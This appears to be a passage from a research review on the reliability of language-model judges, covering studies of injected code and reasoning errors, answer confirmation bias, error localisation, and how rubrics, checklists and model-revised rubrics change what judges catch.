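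In the table, a judge counts as reacting if the probability it gave fell by more than 0.05. The last column shows the chance that the judge gave a real accepted submission a higher probability than a real rejected one, which measures how well it ranked them.

| Judge | Reacted to faults | Reacted to harmless edits | Difference in percentage points | Ranking of real submissions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
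| GPT-5.2 | 78.5% | 12.0% | 66.5 | 0.75 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 76.0% | 15.0% | 61.0 | 0.90 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 56.1% | 7.8% | 48.3 | 0.73 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 68.5% | 0.8% | 67.7 | 0.62 |

DeepSeek was by far the best at ranking submissions, but it was also the most sensitive to edits that didn't change what the code does. Its estimate fell by 0.124 on average when `i++` became `++i`. Claude reacted to only one harmless edit in 129.

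The judges' estimates fell more for obvious bugs. When an addition became a subtraction, they fell by 0.67 to 0.87 on average. The judges differed most on the smaller variable, where Gemini's estimate fell by 0.22 and the other three judges' estimates fell by 0.40 to 0.45.

Amin and colleagues found that Claude was clearly better than Gemini at telling faults from harmless edits. When the judges could also read participants' conversations with AI tools, Claude scored 0.70 at ranking submissions and Gemini 0.77, a difference within the margins of error. The researchers conclude that these are separate abilities, but their experiment wasn't designed to find out why the two judges differ.

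Part of the answer may be that the two tests require different comparisons. To rank submissions, a judge has to compare programs by different people for different problems, so it loses accuracy if it is too generous about one problem and too harsh about another. These tendencies cancel out when it compares a program with an altered copy of the same program. The faults also differ, since the contest rejected 147 of the 359 failed submissions for running out of time, and none of the four inserted faults tests whether a judge can recognise a slow algorithm. Claude could be good at noticing a wrong line but poor at assessing a whole program.

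Gemini's tendency to give extreme scores may also have hurt its performance. With the conversations available, it gave 181 of the 517 real submissions a probability of exactly 1, and an estimate that extreme may not change without strong evidence.

The inserted faults are less certain to be real bugs than those in some other studies. Amin and colleagues did not run the altered programs, because the contest's hidden tests run only inside its official system. They identify 35 of the 348 altered copies in which the edit might have no effect. Some of the edits that made a variable smaller may also be harmless, because the tool altered the first suitable declaration it found, whether or not that variable ever had to hold a large number. Gemini's weak reaction to this fault may therefore be partly correct.

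The judges ranked real submissions much better when they were given the full problem statement, which includes the limits on the input. The ranking scores of GPT-5.2, Claude and Gemini were 0.13 to 0.30 higher than in an earlier run, when the judges received only a label for each problem. The statement very likely also helps with faults like the smaller variable, but the researchers did not run the altered programs without it.

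### Scoring how much repair a program needs

A pass-or-fail verdict fails a program with one wrong symbol just as it fails one that needs a new algorithm. *Benchmarking Code LLM-as-a-Judge via Constrained Perturbation and Calibration* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) instead scored programs by the work needed to make them ready for use.

| Score | Work needed | Example of an edit |
|---|---|---|
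| 5 | None | rewriting the code in another good style |
| 4 | Works, but needs tidying | replacing clear names with single letters |
| 3 | Works, but needs restructuring | duplicating code |
| 2 | A small repair | adding an off-by-one error |
| 1 | A major repair | substituting a plausible but wrong algorithm |
| 0 | Starting again | pairing the program with an unrelated task |

The researchers wrote 45 rules for altering programs, with help from a language model, and had other models apply one or more rules to each program. The most damaging rule applied to a program determined its target score. Programs meant to score 3 or 4 had to pass every test, and those meant to score 1 or 2 had to fail at least one. This kept equivalent mutants, which behave the same as the original program, out of the faulty group. An experienced programmer then checked all 1,962 programs, spending about 25 seconds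 on each, and left 73% of the target scores unchanged.

Wang and colleagues tested DeepSeek-V3.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash with three scoring methods, and all six combinations gave scores that were too low. Excluding programs for unrelated tasks, the correct scores averaged 2.94, while the judges' averages ranged from 1.39 to 2.36. The researchers suggest that training models to be helpful encourages them to report defects. They did not test this explanation, but it would fit the false alarms in the other studies.

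With the simplest method, the correlation between the judges' verdicts and whether the programs worked was 0.35 to 0.40, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Since working and broken programs were about equally common, this means the judges rejected broken programs at most about 40 percentage points more often than working ones. A method that let the judge run the code and use other tools improved the correlation by about a fifth.

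No method did much better than chance at telling whether a program needed a small change or a major one. The judges were at a disadvantage, however, because they saw only the damaged program and had to work out what a good version would look like. The programmer who set the correct scores could see the original program, the rules the models had applied and every line they had changed, so the size of the repair was clear.

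## Whether judges check the reasoning or only the final answer

A mathematical solution can contain a wrong step and still end in the right answer. *LLMs cannot find reasoning errors, but can correct them* (Tyen, Mansoor and colleagues, 2023) gives a similar example from a word-sorting task. Google's PaLM 2 had to sort four words alphabetically. Its fourth step left out "hypochlorite", but its final list had all four words in the correct order.

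Solutions that reach the right answer often contain a wrong step when the problem is hard. In *ProcessBench* (2024), a set of 3,400 mathematics solutions that people checked for errors, 3.5% of the solutions with right answers to grade-school problems contained a wrong step, compared with 51.8% for the hardest problems.

A developer who has an answer key can check final answers without a judge. The developer uses the judge to assess the reasoning, for instance so that training rewards sound arguments rather than lucky guesses. If the judge's verdict depends mostly on the final answer, its approval is weak evidence that the steps are correct.

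### Four ways to corrupt a solution

*Does CoT-Pass@k Really Check the CoT?* tested the judges behind a published measure of reasoning. The older measure, Pass@k, counts a problem as solved if any of a model's *k* attempts reaches the right answer. CoT-Pass@k also requires a judge to approve the reasoning in that attempt. ("CoT" is short for chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes before its answer.)

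The researchers took 720 solutions with correct answers and had a program make four faulty copies of each. An invented problem shows what the edits do. A school buys 6 boxes of 14 pencils, throws away 9 broken ones and shares the rest equally among 5 classes that already have 8 pencils each. How many pencils does each class have now?

| Version | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 | Step 4 | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
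| Clean | 6 × 14 = 84 | 84 − 9 = 75 | 75 ÷ 5 = 15 | 15 + 8 = 23 | 23 |
| Wrong number in the middle | 6 × 14 = 84 | 84 − 9 = **76** | 75 ÷ 5 = 15 | 15 + 8 = 23 | 23 |
| Missing ending | 6 × 14 = 84 | 84 − 9 = 75 | 75 ÷ 5 = 15 | (deleted) | 23 |
| Wrong final answer | 6 × 14 = 84 | 84 − 9 = 75 | 75 ÷ 5 = 15 | 15 + 8 = 23 | **24** |
| Consistent wrong answer | 6 × 14 = 84 | 84 − 9 = 75 | 75 ÷ 5 = 15 | 15 + 8 = **24** | **24** |

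In the real test, the wrong number in the middle of the reasoning never appeared in the question or the answer. Every wrong number was close to the one it replaced, such as one or two away or with two digits swapped. The missing ending was the last quarter of the reasoning.

A judge that checks every step should reject all four faulty copies. A judge that solves the problem itself and compares answers will reject the two that end in 24 but has no reason to reject the two that end in 23. A judge that only compares the stated answer with the working will reject the plain wrong answer, because the working leads to 23. It will approve the wrong answer that matches its working.

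The most informative edit changes the final answer to a wrong one and adds a false step to the working so that the two agree. This version has one more error than the version where only the answer is changed, so a judge that checks the mathematics should reject it at least as often. If the judge approves it more often instead, the judge must have been relying on the match between the answer and the working.

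### What the judges approved

Two small Qwen3.5 models wrote the solutions. The problems came from a 2026 American competition, presented in English, Turkish and Portuguese, and from a Turkish olympiad and Portuguese school exams. Three judges each assessed every version three times, and the majority verdict counted. The judges were DeepSeek's V4-Flash, Alibaba's Qwen3.6, and R1-distill, an 8-billion-parameter model that was the original judge for CoT-Pass@k.

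| Version | Approved by V4-Flash | Approved by Qwen3.6 | Approved by R1-distill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 93% | 98% | 90% |
| Wrong number in the middle | 93% | 98% | 92% |
| Missing ending | 85% | 92% | 87% |
| Wrong final answer | 18% | 34% | 71% |
| Consistent wrong answer | 25% | 54% | 62% |

A wrong number in the middle of the text had no measurable effect on any judge, so paired discrimination was about zero. Requiring all three verdicts to be favourable didn't help. Removing the ending led to a drop of only 3 to 8 percentage points, even though the cut left a visible break in the text.

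V4-Flash and Qwen3.6 approved a wrong answer more often when the working agreed with it. Qwen3.6's approval rate rose by 20 percentage points, but it still rejected 46% of the solutions with matching working, perhaps because it had solved those problems itself.

R1-distill shows a different weakness, approving most wrong answers even when the working contradicted them. *How Long Reasoning Chains Influence LLMs' Judgment of Answer Factuality* (2026) warns that reasoning can persuade judges when they should be verifying it. This might explain R1-distill's approvals, but the audit did not examine their cause.

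The prompt told judges to put a "strong emphasis on the reasoning process" and to look for calculation errors and missing steps even if the answer was correct, so vague instructions are not a good explanation here.

The wrong numbers may have been too minor to matter, though. Outside the school exams, the typical solution was 12,000 to 24,000 tokens long (a token is a word or part of one), and the researchers did not check by hand whether later steps used the altered number. A reader could dismiss one wrong number in a text that long as a slip. But that doesn't explain why judges preferred the consistent wrong answer, and it is hard to believe that nearly all 720 altered numbers were harmless.

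The results also change how to read CoT-Pass@k. With 64 attempts per problem and Qwen3.6 as the judge, requiring the judge's approval lowered the scores of older Qwen2.5 models by 19.7 points on average, but those of newer models by only 4.1. The newer models may reason more soundly, but a judge that overlooks wrong steps would also produce a small drop for any model that usually gets the answer right and writes working that agrees with it.

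Qwen3.6 takes at least some account of the reasoning. It rejected 38% of the older models' solutions that had right answers, so something other than the answer must have affected its verdicts. Nobody checked whether those rejections were justified.

### Judges that confirm the answer

In *An Enigma of Artificial Reason*, Sun, Yeo and colleagues (2026) tested more powerful judges on 1,001 solutions with right answers but bad reasoning. They shuffled the steps, removed an essential one, deleted from the question a fact that the solution needed, or had a model write a circular argument. Nine reasoning models then graded the solutions from 0 to 3, and any grade below 3 counted as catching the flaw.

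Each of the nine models could solve at least 94.7% of the original problems. Yet OpenAI's o1 gave full marks to 74.8% of the flawed solutions, and GPT-5 to 48.4%. Claude Fable 5 did best, giving full marks to 16.6%. Every model gave full marks to at least 90.5% of the sound solutions, so the better judges were not marking everything down.

In one case, a circular solution to a problem about toy trucks justified its answer of 20 with a made-up "Principle of Quantifiable Equilibrium". GPT-6 Astra awarded full marks, crediting the student with reasoning equivalent to the equation *t* + 2*t* = 60, which the solution did not contain.

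Sun and colleagues call this "answer confirmation bias", in which a model works out the correct answer, sees that the solution has it, and then overlooks or excuses the bad steps. Their nine models caught at least 97.4% of flawed solutions with wrong answers, but that comparison is not a fair test of the explanation because another model wrote those solutions from scratch, with different kinds of error that may have been easier to find.

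In a better test, the researchers took flawed solutions that four open-weight models had approved and changed only the final answer, adding 1 to it. Between 50% and 87% of the verdicts changed to rejections, depending on the model. In a related experiment, they left the text unchanged but replaced the model's internal representation of the right answer with that of the wrong one. This reversed 52% to 86% of the verdicts.

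A judge should reject a wrong answer, so these reversals are not mistakes in themselves, but they show that a wrong answer could change a verdict that flawed reasoning had not. Some of these judges were also lenient. Qwen3-4B still approved about half of the solutions once they had both flawed reasoning and a wrong answer.

Process reward models, which are trained specifically to score each step, had a similar problem. One of them, Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B, caught 94% of the flawed solutions that reached a wrong answer but only 68% of those that reached the right one.

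Sun and colleagues compare the models with 195 people, who solved 81% of some easier problems and caught 75% of the flawed solutions with right answers. People's grading was much closer to their problem-solving ability than the models' was, but they also marked down 17% of the sound solutions. Claude Fable 5 was the best grader by catch rate minus false-alarm rate, scoring at least 74 points on harder problems, compared with about 58 for people and 42 to 48 for GPT-5.

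### Detecting an error and locating it

A judge detects an error if it flags the solution that contains it, and locates the error if it also names the right step. Every flag on a faulty solution names either the right step or a wrong one, so

$$\text{detection rate}=\text{location rate}+\text{rate of flags on the wrong step}.$$

The difference matters for repairing a solution. Tyen and colleagues found that models were bad at finding mistakes but could often correct them when given the location.

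In *C2-Faith*, Mittal and Arike (2026) measured both rates. They started with 450 correct solutions from PRM800K, a collection in which people had labelled every step. The typical solution had 13 steps. A language model then rewrote one step in the middle of each solution so that it looked plausible but didn't follow, for example by changing "add 19x" to "subtract 19x". The other steps stayed the same.

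In one task, judges saw the solution up to a given step and had to decide whether that step followed. In the other, they read the whole solution and had to name the wrong step, if any. Mittal and Arike also gave the judges the unaltered solutions to measure false alarms.

| | GPT-4.1 | DeepSeek-V3.1 | o4-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| *One step at a time* | | | |
| Altered steps caught | 83% | 95% | 92% |
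| Correct steps flagged | 11% | 30% | 10% |
| *Whole solution* | | | |
| Altered solutions flagged | 89% | 88% | 94% |
| Altered step named | 58% | 56% | 68% |
| Correct solutions flagged | 55% | 49% | 40% |

The share of errors the judges located was 26 to 33 percentage points lower than the share they detected. Many of the wrong guesses were close, and when a judge flagged an altered solution, it named a step within two of the right one in 76% to 81% of cases. All three judges tended to name a step that was too early.

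The false alarms on whole solutions are striking. They are partly a result of length, since each correct step is another chance to make a mistaken complaint. If a judge wrongly objects to a share $f$ of correct steps, and its mistakes are independent, it will flag a correct solution of $L$ steps with probability

$$1-(1-f)^L.$$

With $f=0.05$ and $L=13$, that is 49%.

Since the judges flagged 40% to 55% of correct solutions, the detection rates of around 90% are not very impressive. The location rates of 56% to 68% are more convincing, because a judge that picked one of 13 steps at random would be right about 8% of the time.

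These results seem to conflict with the audit of CoT-Pass@k, in which judges missed almost every wrong number in the middle of a solution, but the tasks were different. In C2-Faith, o4-mini caught 93% of steps in which only a number had changed, but it was looking at a specific step in a short solution, and the rewritten step was meant to break the logic. The audit's judges had to find one altered figure in thousands of words. Judges can evidently recognise a wrong step behind a right answer, but they are much less likely to find it when they have to search a long solution.

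### Missing steps

Judges seem to have more trouble with missing steps than with wrong ones. Mittal and Arike removed between 10% and 70% of the steps from the middle of each solution and had judges score its completeness from 0 to 4. Even with 70% removed, the average scores were 2.9 to 3.3. GPT-4.1 gave an average of 2.2 when it could also see the full solution and a list of the deleted steps. The 2.2 is a useful comparison, but it did not come from human graders, and GPT-4.1 was also one of the judges being tested.

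Missing steps were also hard for all nine models in Sun and colleagues' test, and people did little better than chance on them. The instructions may partly explain this, because the grading examples included a solution with shuffled steps and one that relied on missing facts, but none with a missing step. The prompt covered missing steps only in general terms, by instructing graders to look for "logical gaps" and listing "logical leaps" among significant errors.

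*LogicGraph* (2026) describes a natural error of this kind. A model had to prove that something was "controlled" from a set of facts and rules. It cited two relevant facts but omitted the rule connecting them to the conclusion. A formal proof checker rejected the step, but the language-model judges approved it, apparently because they had filled in the missing rule themselves. Developers cannot rely on a judge that fills such gaps to check whether a proof is complete.

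### Scores on step-by-step benchmarks

Tyen and colleagues' 2023 benchmark used natural errors, drawn from 2,186 pieces of reasoning by PaLM 2 on tasks such as sorting words and tracking objects as people swap them. For most tasks, at least three people marked the first mistake in each piece, and they agreed almost perfectly. GPT-4, the best of the five models tested, correctly located the first mistake, or correctly reported that there was none, only 53% of the time.

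Newer models do much better. In *Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on Their Chain-of-Thought?*, von Recum, Girrbach and Akata (2026) reran the test with the whole text in one prompt. OpenAI's o3 scored between 64% and 92% on the five tasks, compared with 17% to 62% for GPT-4.

ProcessBench also uses natural errors and requires the judge to identify the first wrong step. Its score is the harmonic mean of $a$, the share of faulty solutions in which the judge identifies that step, and $b$, the share of correct solutions the judge approves.

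$$F_1=\frac{2ab}{a+b}$$

The $F_1$ score penalises a judge that approves nearly everything. On the hardest problems, Qwen2.5-Math-72B approved 96% of correct solutions but located only 19% of the errors. Its $F_1$ is 32, whereas a plain average of the two rates would be 58.

In *PRMBench* (2025), a language model injected errors into correct solutions, and judges must give a verdict on every step. *GPRM* (Zhang, Jiao and colleagues, November 2026) reports scores on both PRMBench and ProcessBench, though the general-purpose judges in its comparison are old. The reasoning model o1-mini scored well above GPT-4o on ProcessBench (87.9 to 61.9), but only slightly above it on PRMBench (68.8 to 66.8). The benchmarks calculate scores differently, so this does not show that injected errors are harder, but a judge's lead on one benchmark may not carry over to the other.

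*Hard2Verify* again used natural errors, taken from solutions that GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 wrote for recent olympiad problems. On the same $F_1$ measure, GPT-5 scored 89.5 at deciding whether a solution contained any error and 69.7 at finding the first one. GPT-4.1 scored 33.6 and 21.3 on these two tasks. The weaker judges did badly mainly because they marked nearly every step as correct.

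Judges also have difficulty locating errors outside mathematics. In *AgentProcessBench* (2026), which covers AI agents that use tools, Gemini 3 Flash labelled 81.6% of steps correctly but identified the first error in only 65.8% of cases. The paper suggests that an early mistake causes later ones, so a judge can detect that something has gone wrong without identifying where it began.

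## Whether rubrics and checklists help judges find errors

A judge is more likely to find an error if its instructions say what to look for. Suppose an answer about a mild headache recommends taking 2,000 mg of paracetamol at once, twice the usual maximum single dose for adults. If the rubric includes the criterion "recommends no more than 1,000 mg per dose", the judge only has to compare two numbers. If the rubric covers only tone, clarity and when to see a doctor, the faulty answer can score as high as the clean one. If the rubric requires a list of side effects that the user never asked for, the judge will fail good answers along with bad ones. Studies have found all three effects, sometimes in the same experiment.

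### Specific and general criteria

Farrow and colleagues compared three kinds of rubric on MedHallu, a set of medical questions, each with a correct answer and a plausible wrong one written by a language model. They used the 490 pairs in which the correct answer made sense without the research paper it came from.

One rubric had the same 12 criteria for every question, covering such things as medical accuracy, relevance and completeness. The other two came from published methods in which language models write a rubric for each question. OpenRubrics is meant to produce broad principles, while RubricHub's criteria name particular facts. For a question about the cause of type 1 diabetes, a general criterion might require only that the answer be correct, while a specific one might require it to mention an immune attack on insulin-producing cells.

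Three judges scored every answer separately. The table gives the paired AUROC, where 0.5 is chance.

| Rubric | Criteria per question | Qwen3-14B | Llama-3-70B | GPT-4.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same for every question | 12 | 0.583 | 0.649 | 0.794 |
| Broad principles (OpenRubrics) | about 8 | 0.626 | 0.658 | 0.669 |
| Named facts (RubricHub) | about 29 | 0.785 | 0.817 | 0.826 |

Naming the facts helped the weaker judges most. GPT-4.1 led Qwen3-14B by 0.21 with the general rubric but by only 0.04 with the specific one, presumably because a judge that is told the relevant fact doesn't have to know it. GPT-4.1's overall gain was within the margins of error. With the specific rubric, its score rose from 0.641 to 0.792 on the 195 hardest pairs but fell slightly on the easier ones.

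GPT-4.1 did clearly worse with OpenRubrics, which writes a new rubric for each question, than with the fixed list. One possible reason is that the fixed list had explicit criteria for accuracy and medical guidelines, and those criteria produced most of the score difference between correct and wrong answers. Criteria on relevance and completeness contributed little.

Farrow and colleagues also recalculated the scores for the hardest pairs after removing the RubricHub criteria that named checkable facts. GPT-4.1's paired AUROC fell from 0.792 to 0.662, and the share of tied scores rose from 4% to 39%.

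The models that wrote RubricHub's specific rubrics had an unusual advantage, however, because the correct answers came from the conclusions of research abstracts and the models could see the rest of each abstract. On the hardest pairs, Farrow and colleagues tried a much simpler check, using a small model that only estimates whether one text supports another. It compared each answer with the abstract, without a rubric, and did nearly as well. Much of the benefit therefore probably came from the source text, and a rubric writer without one should expect a smaller gain.

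### Dangerous errors that leave the score unchanged

Farrow and colleagues then injected errors into answers that OpenAI's o3 had written to questions from three medical benchmarks that use rubrics. Physicians wrote the rubrics for two of them, OpenAI's HealthBench and HealthBench Professional. The model that inserted the errors did not see the rubrics, so it could not target or avoid particular criteria. Each benchmark's usual judge scored both the original and altered answers.

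| Benchmark | Original scored higher | Same score | Faulty copy scored higher | Paired AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HealthBench | 31% | 58% | 11% | 0.599 |
| LiveMedBench | 16% | 77% | 7% | 0.544 |
| HealthBench Professional | 7% | 89% | 4% | 0.516 |

A tie was the most common result on all three. The judge assessed each criterion separately, so a tie nearly always meant that the error had not changed any verdict. HealthBench Professional had more ties than HealthBench, probably in part because it has only about two criteria per question, compared with 11 for HealthBench.

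The table shows eight of the 13 error types, with the share of clinical reviews that said the error could change a patient's diagnosis or treatment. Each share is based on only 18 reviews.

| Injected error | Reviews that called it significant | HealthBench score fell |
|---|---|---|
| Tells a patient who needs care to wait | 100% | 73% |
| Wrong treatment | 94% | 61% |
| Treatment unsafe for this patient | 94% | 57% |
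| Missing step or safeguard | 94% | 34% |
| Wrong diagnosis | 78% | 31% |
| Wrong dose | 100% | 20% |
| Made-up evidence | 50% | 19% |
| Wrong threshold, such as a blood pressure target | 100% | 16% |

(The other five types were an unsupported extra diagnosis, unneeded urgency, overconfidence, overgeneralisation and failure to ask for more information.)

Some of the ties may be reasonable. In one pair, the injected error was an invented study cited for a correct figure about hair transplants. A doctor thought the false citation might persuade a patient to have the operation, while a physiotherapist thought it would not affect the patient's care. But debatable errors can't explain the results for doses and thresholds. Every reviewer of those pairs thought the error mattered, yet at least four in five such errors did not lower the score.

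The pattern makes sense if the rubrics are the main limit. A physician writing criteria for a question about chest pain can foresee that a good answer should send the patient to hospital, but would find it much harder to foresee every number an answer might contain. On HealthBench, criteria written for the particular question did better than criteria shared between questions (paired AUROC of 0.61 compared with 0.54).

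Adding more criteria helped little. Farrow and colleagues grouped HealthBench questions by rubric length and found fewer ties with longer rubrics. But the extra criteria broke ties in favor of both the original answer and the one with the error, and a criterion unrelated to the error can only add noise. Among pairs with different scores, the original won 88% of the time with the shortest rubrics and 68% with the longest. The paired AUROC was 0.57 for the shortest and 0.60 for the longest, with wide margins of error.

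Changing the judge made a modest difference overall. On a similar set of HealthBench pairs, GPT-4.1 had a paired AUROC of 0.608, GLM-5.2 0.619 and Gemini 3.1 Pro 0.656. None of them scored the original higher in most pairs. But the gap was large for some errors. For unsupported extra diagnoses, Gemini's paired AUROC was 0.780 and GPT-4.1's was 0.512, so changing the judge could help as well as improving coverage.

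### Naming the error in advance

One remedy is to add a criterion for each known type of error. When Farrow and colleagues did this on part of HealthBench, the judge detected 91% of the made-up evidence, 86% of the cases of unneeded urgency and 62% of the wrong treatments. It also often labeled real studies as fabricated, particularly those published after its training data ended, because the added criteria did not include information about which studies exist.

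*Critical or Compliant?* includes a small experiment that shows how much a judge's results depend on the wording of its prompt. The researchers took explanations of moral judgements about pictured situations and removed a necessary premise from some, added a contradiction to others, and invented a detail in others. They then gave a judge three prompts. The first only asked whether the reasoning contained an error, the second defined the three types of error, and the third also told the judge to look for missing premises.

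| Prompt | Omissions caught | Contradictions caught | Invented details caught | Clean explanations flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any error | 31% | 75% | 82% | 20% |
| Three types defined | 79% | 98% | 99% | 20% |
| Look for omissions | 90% | 82% | 80% | 50% |

Defining the error types in the prompt raised the judge's detection rate for omissions by 48 percentage points without increasing false alarms. With the prompt aimed at omissions, the judge caught another 11% of them, but it flagged half of the clean explanations and got worse at finding the other errors. The detection rate for omissions minus the false-alarm rate was 11 points with the simplest prompt, 59 with the one that included definitions and 40 with the one aimed at omissions.

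The middle prompt may have had an advantage. The researchers screened the test items with a model judge that used the same three types, and they regenerated explanations that failed. This could have removed many of the omissions that such a judge would miss. More generally, as the paper acknowledges, the person writing the prompt has to suspect the right kind of error beforehand.

Checking every claim against outside evidence avoids that difficulty. Farrow and colleagues tested this on 380 HealthBench pairs whose two versions had received the same rubric score, excluding pairs where the error was missing information. A model split each answer into claims, searched for evidence on each one and decided whether the results supported it. It picked out the injected error as a claim to check in 88.7% of cases and found it unsupported in 87.5% of those, so it caught about 78% of these errors, which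 the rubrics had missed.

It also found unsupported claims in 55.3% of the original answers. Nobody had verified those answers, so some of these flags may be correct. But a developer who rejected every flagged answer would reject more than half of the originals. The faulty copies contain nearly all the same claims plus the injected error. If flags on the original claims and flags on the injected error were independent, about 90% of the copies would fail, giving a paired discrimination of roughly 0.35. The check would be useful on pairs that the rubric did not distinguish, but it is too imprecise for automatic rejection.

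### Checks that must all pass

Checklists often have a rule that an answer passes only if every check gets a "yes". Asgari and colleagues studied this rule using reports in which an agent had to list the security weaknesses of simulated cloud systems. The judge could see a full inventory of each system. Of the reports, 24 were correct and 48 had a single flaw, such as a missed weakness or an invented one.

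Asgari wrote six checks for each system, aimed at the planted weaknesses. Claude Opus wrote 12 checks for each system from the inventory alone. These are the results with Claude Sonnet as the judge:

| Rubric | Correct reports passed | Flawed reports caught |
|---|---|---|
| First two hand-written checks | 96% | 52% |
| First four hand-written checks | 96% | 74% |
| All six hand-written checks | 96% | 100% |
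| Twelve generated checks | 4% | 100% |

Each extra hand-written check covered a flaw that the others missed, and none required anything that a correct report lacked. The generated checks failed nearly every correct report, mostly because they required things outside the task. One checked for a recommendation to switch off anonymous access, although the agent only had to report that it was on.

With the same judge and the same reports, the share of correct reports that passed ranged from 2% with eight generated checks to 100% with no rubric. But with no rubric, Sonnet also passed every report with a missed weakness. Rewriting the checks as a paragraph, or having the judge score each one from 1 to 5, changed the results by only a few points.

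The experiment shows that the content of the checks can greatly change the verdicts, and that a checklist can catch every flaw and still be useless. It does not fairly compare people and models as rubric writers, because Asgari knew which weaknesses were planted and Opus did not have that information. Some of the generated checks would also have been right if the task had required advice on fixing the problems.

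A checklist can fail most good outputs even when each check looks sound, for the same reason that long correct solutions attract false alarms: each check, like each step, is another chance for a mistake. If check $j$ wrongly fails a share $f_j$ of good outputs, and the mistakes are independent, the share that passes all $k$ checks is

$$P(\text{pass})=\prod_{j=1}^{k}(1-f_j).$$

If ten checks each wrongly fail 5% of good outputs, and they do so independently, the share of good outputs that pass all ten is $0.95^{10}\approx 0.60$. Together the checks reject 40% of good outputs, which a reviewer could miss by looking at them one at a time, since each passes 95%. If all ten checks failed the same outputs, 95% would pass, and if no two ever failed the same output, only half would. Asgari and colleagues multiplied the individual pass rates for 12 versions of their rubrics and came within two percentage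 points of the actual results.

The same arithmetic explains how a specific rubric can look good in one study and bad in another. Among the hardest pairs in the MedHallu test, the correct and wrong answers both failed the same 73% of the criteria that named facts. This did little harm because both answers lost the same points, so the comparison depended on the other criteria. If the correct answers had needed to meet every criterion, almost none would have passed.

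Allowing one failed check lets many more good outputs pass. In the example with ten checks, it raises the pass rate from 60% to 91%. On a larger set of 108 security reports, the same change raised the share of correct reports that passed a generated checklist from 6% to 69%. But an error covered by only one check would then not be enough to fail an output.

### Why accuracy hides the problem

That generated checklist caught 98.6% of the flawed reports in the larger set but passed only 5.6% of the correct ones. Accuracy combines these two rates according to the share $p$ of outputs that are faulty:

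$$\text{accuracy}=p\times\text{catch rate}+(1-p)\times\text{pass rate for good outputs}.$$

If 90% of the test set is faulty, as it may be when experimenters make several faulty copies of each clean answer, the generated checklist is 89% accurate. The hand-written checks, which caught 83.3% of the flaws and passed 97.2% of the correct reports, are only 85% accurate. With equal numbers of good and faulty reports, accuracy is 52% for the generated checklist and 90% for the hand-written checks. The difference is clearer when the false-alarm rate is subtracted from the catch rate, which gives 4 percentage points for the generated checklist and about 81 for the hand-written checks.

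The hand-written checks missed 12 of the 72 flaws in this larger set. All 12 were omissions that Asgari and colleagues introduced after writing the checks, by adding a real weakness to each system's inventory and a report that failed to mention it. The checks caught the other 60 flaws. A rubric written by someone who knows the task can still miss a problem its author did not expect.

A general checklist can also lead a judge to reject many good answers. Asgari and colleagues found this when they had Sonnet judge 160 answers from RAGTruth with checklists that applied to every question. RAGTruth contains answers that models wrote from supplied passages, and people marked any claims the passages did not support, so its errors are natural rather than injected.

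| Checklist | Faithful answers passed | Unfaithful answers caught | Catches minus false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 81% | 88% | 69 points |
| 3 checks | 78% | 93% | 70 points |
| 6 checks | 56% | 96% | 52 points |
| 10 checks | 41% | 95% | 36 points |

With a rubric of three checks, the judge did about as well as with no rubric, and adding seven more checks mostly made it reject good answers. One check prohibited inferences beyond what the source directly supported. Just over half of the faithful answers to questions failed it, because combining several passages usually requires some inference, which the human annotators had accepted. When the judge read the same ten checks as a single paragraph and gave an overall verdict, it passed 75% of the faithful answers, perhaps because one borderline inference no longer decided the result.

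The effect was milder on SummEdits, a set of conversation summaries that people had labelled as consistent or inconsistent. Adding a rubric of ten checks raised the share of inconsistent summaries caught from 76% to 84% but cut the share of consistent ones passed from 91% to 77%.

### When models revise the rubric

Developers often ask a model to look for gaps and ambiguities in a rubric. Asgari and colleagues tested this by having Claude models revise security rubrics in four rounds, without telling the models which reports were correct. The models made the hand-written checks much too strict. Before revision, 97% of correct reports passed. After four rounds, only 6% and 11% passed in two runs with Opus, 6% with Haiku and 64% with Sonnet. Most of the drop came from new requirements for advice on fixing the problems.

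The researchers also started from a better rubric, which Opus had produced by revising the generated checks after seeing 36 reports labelled as correct or flawed. That one revision raised the share of correct reports that passed from 6% to over 80%, and the rubric still caught every error the earlier checks had caught. The revision also added an open-ended check on whether the report mentioned every other real weakness in the inventory, and that check caught all 12 unexpected omissions. Such a broad check can work here because the judge has a complete list to compare with the report, whereas a physician's rubric that says "no medical errors" comes with no such list.

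Further revision without labels ruined this check. Opus deleted it as vague, and the share of unexpected omissions caught fell from 100% to 25% in one run and 8% in another. Sonnet turned it into a fixed list of expected weaknesses, so it no longer caught anything new. Haiku sometimes wrote the expected answer into the check itself. Keeping the number of checks constant did not prevent these problems. On the security reports, the revisions were safe only when the model could delete or merge checks but not write new ones.

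To find out what the revisions had removed, Asgari and colleagues divided the credit for each catch among the checks responsible. They used the Shapley value, a method from game theory for sharing the result of joint work. For a rule that every check must pass, the calculation is simple. If $F$ is the set of checks that failed a report, each of them gets a share of

$$\phi=\frac{1}{|F|}.$$

If a flawed report fails two checks, each check therefore gets half the credit. If it fails only one, that check has made a unique catch, and the report would pass if the check were deleted. Checks that fail a correct report share the blame in the same way. Of the 186 checks that the models deleted from the security rubrics, 78 had made a unique catch and only two had any share of the blame.

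Having a model write its own tests did not reveal the fault in its rubric. In one loop, a model invented reports that should pass or fail, and the judge agreed with at least 71 of its 72 intended verdicts in every round. Yet the judge passed only 6% of the real correct reports. The model treated advice on repairs as part of a good report, so its tests had the same fault as its rubric.

The best safeguard froze checks that came from people or from labelled examples, and used the credit and blame to decide on other changes. This kept nine of ten revised rubrics within 5 points of their original quality. In the tenth, Sonnet had reworded a frozen check so heavily that the system treated it as new. Credit alone would not have been enough, because a check for a rare flaw gets no credit until the labelled data includes that flaw.

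These experiments used only Claude models to revise and apply the rubrics. But the harm also appeared on RAGTruth. Revising the rubric with human labels raised the share of faithful answers that the judge passed from 43% to 71%, and one round of revision without labels then lowered it to 46%.

### Judges that misapply clear criteria

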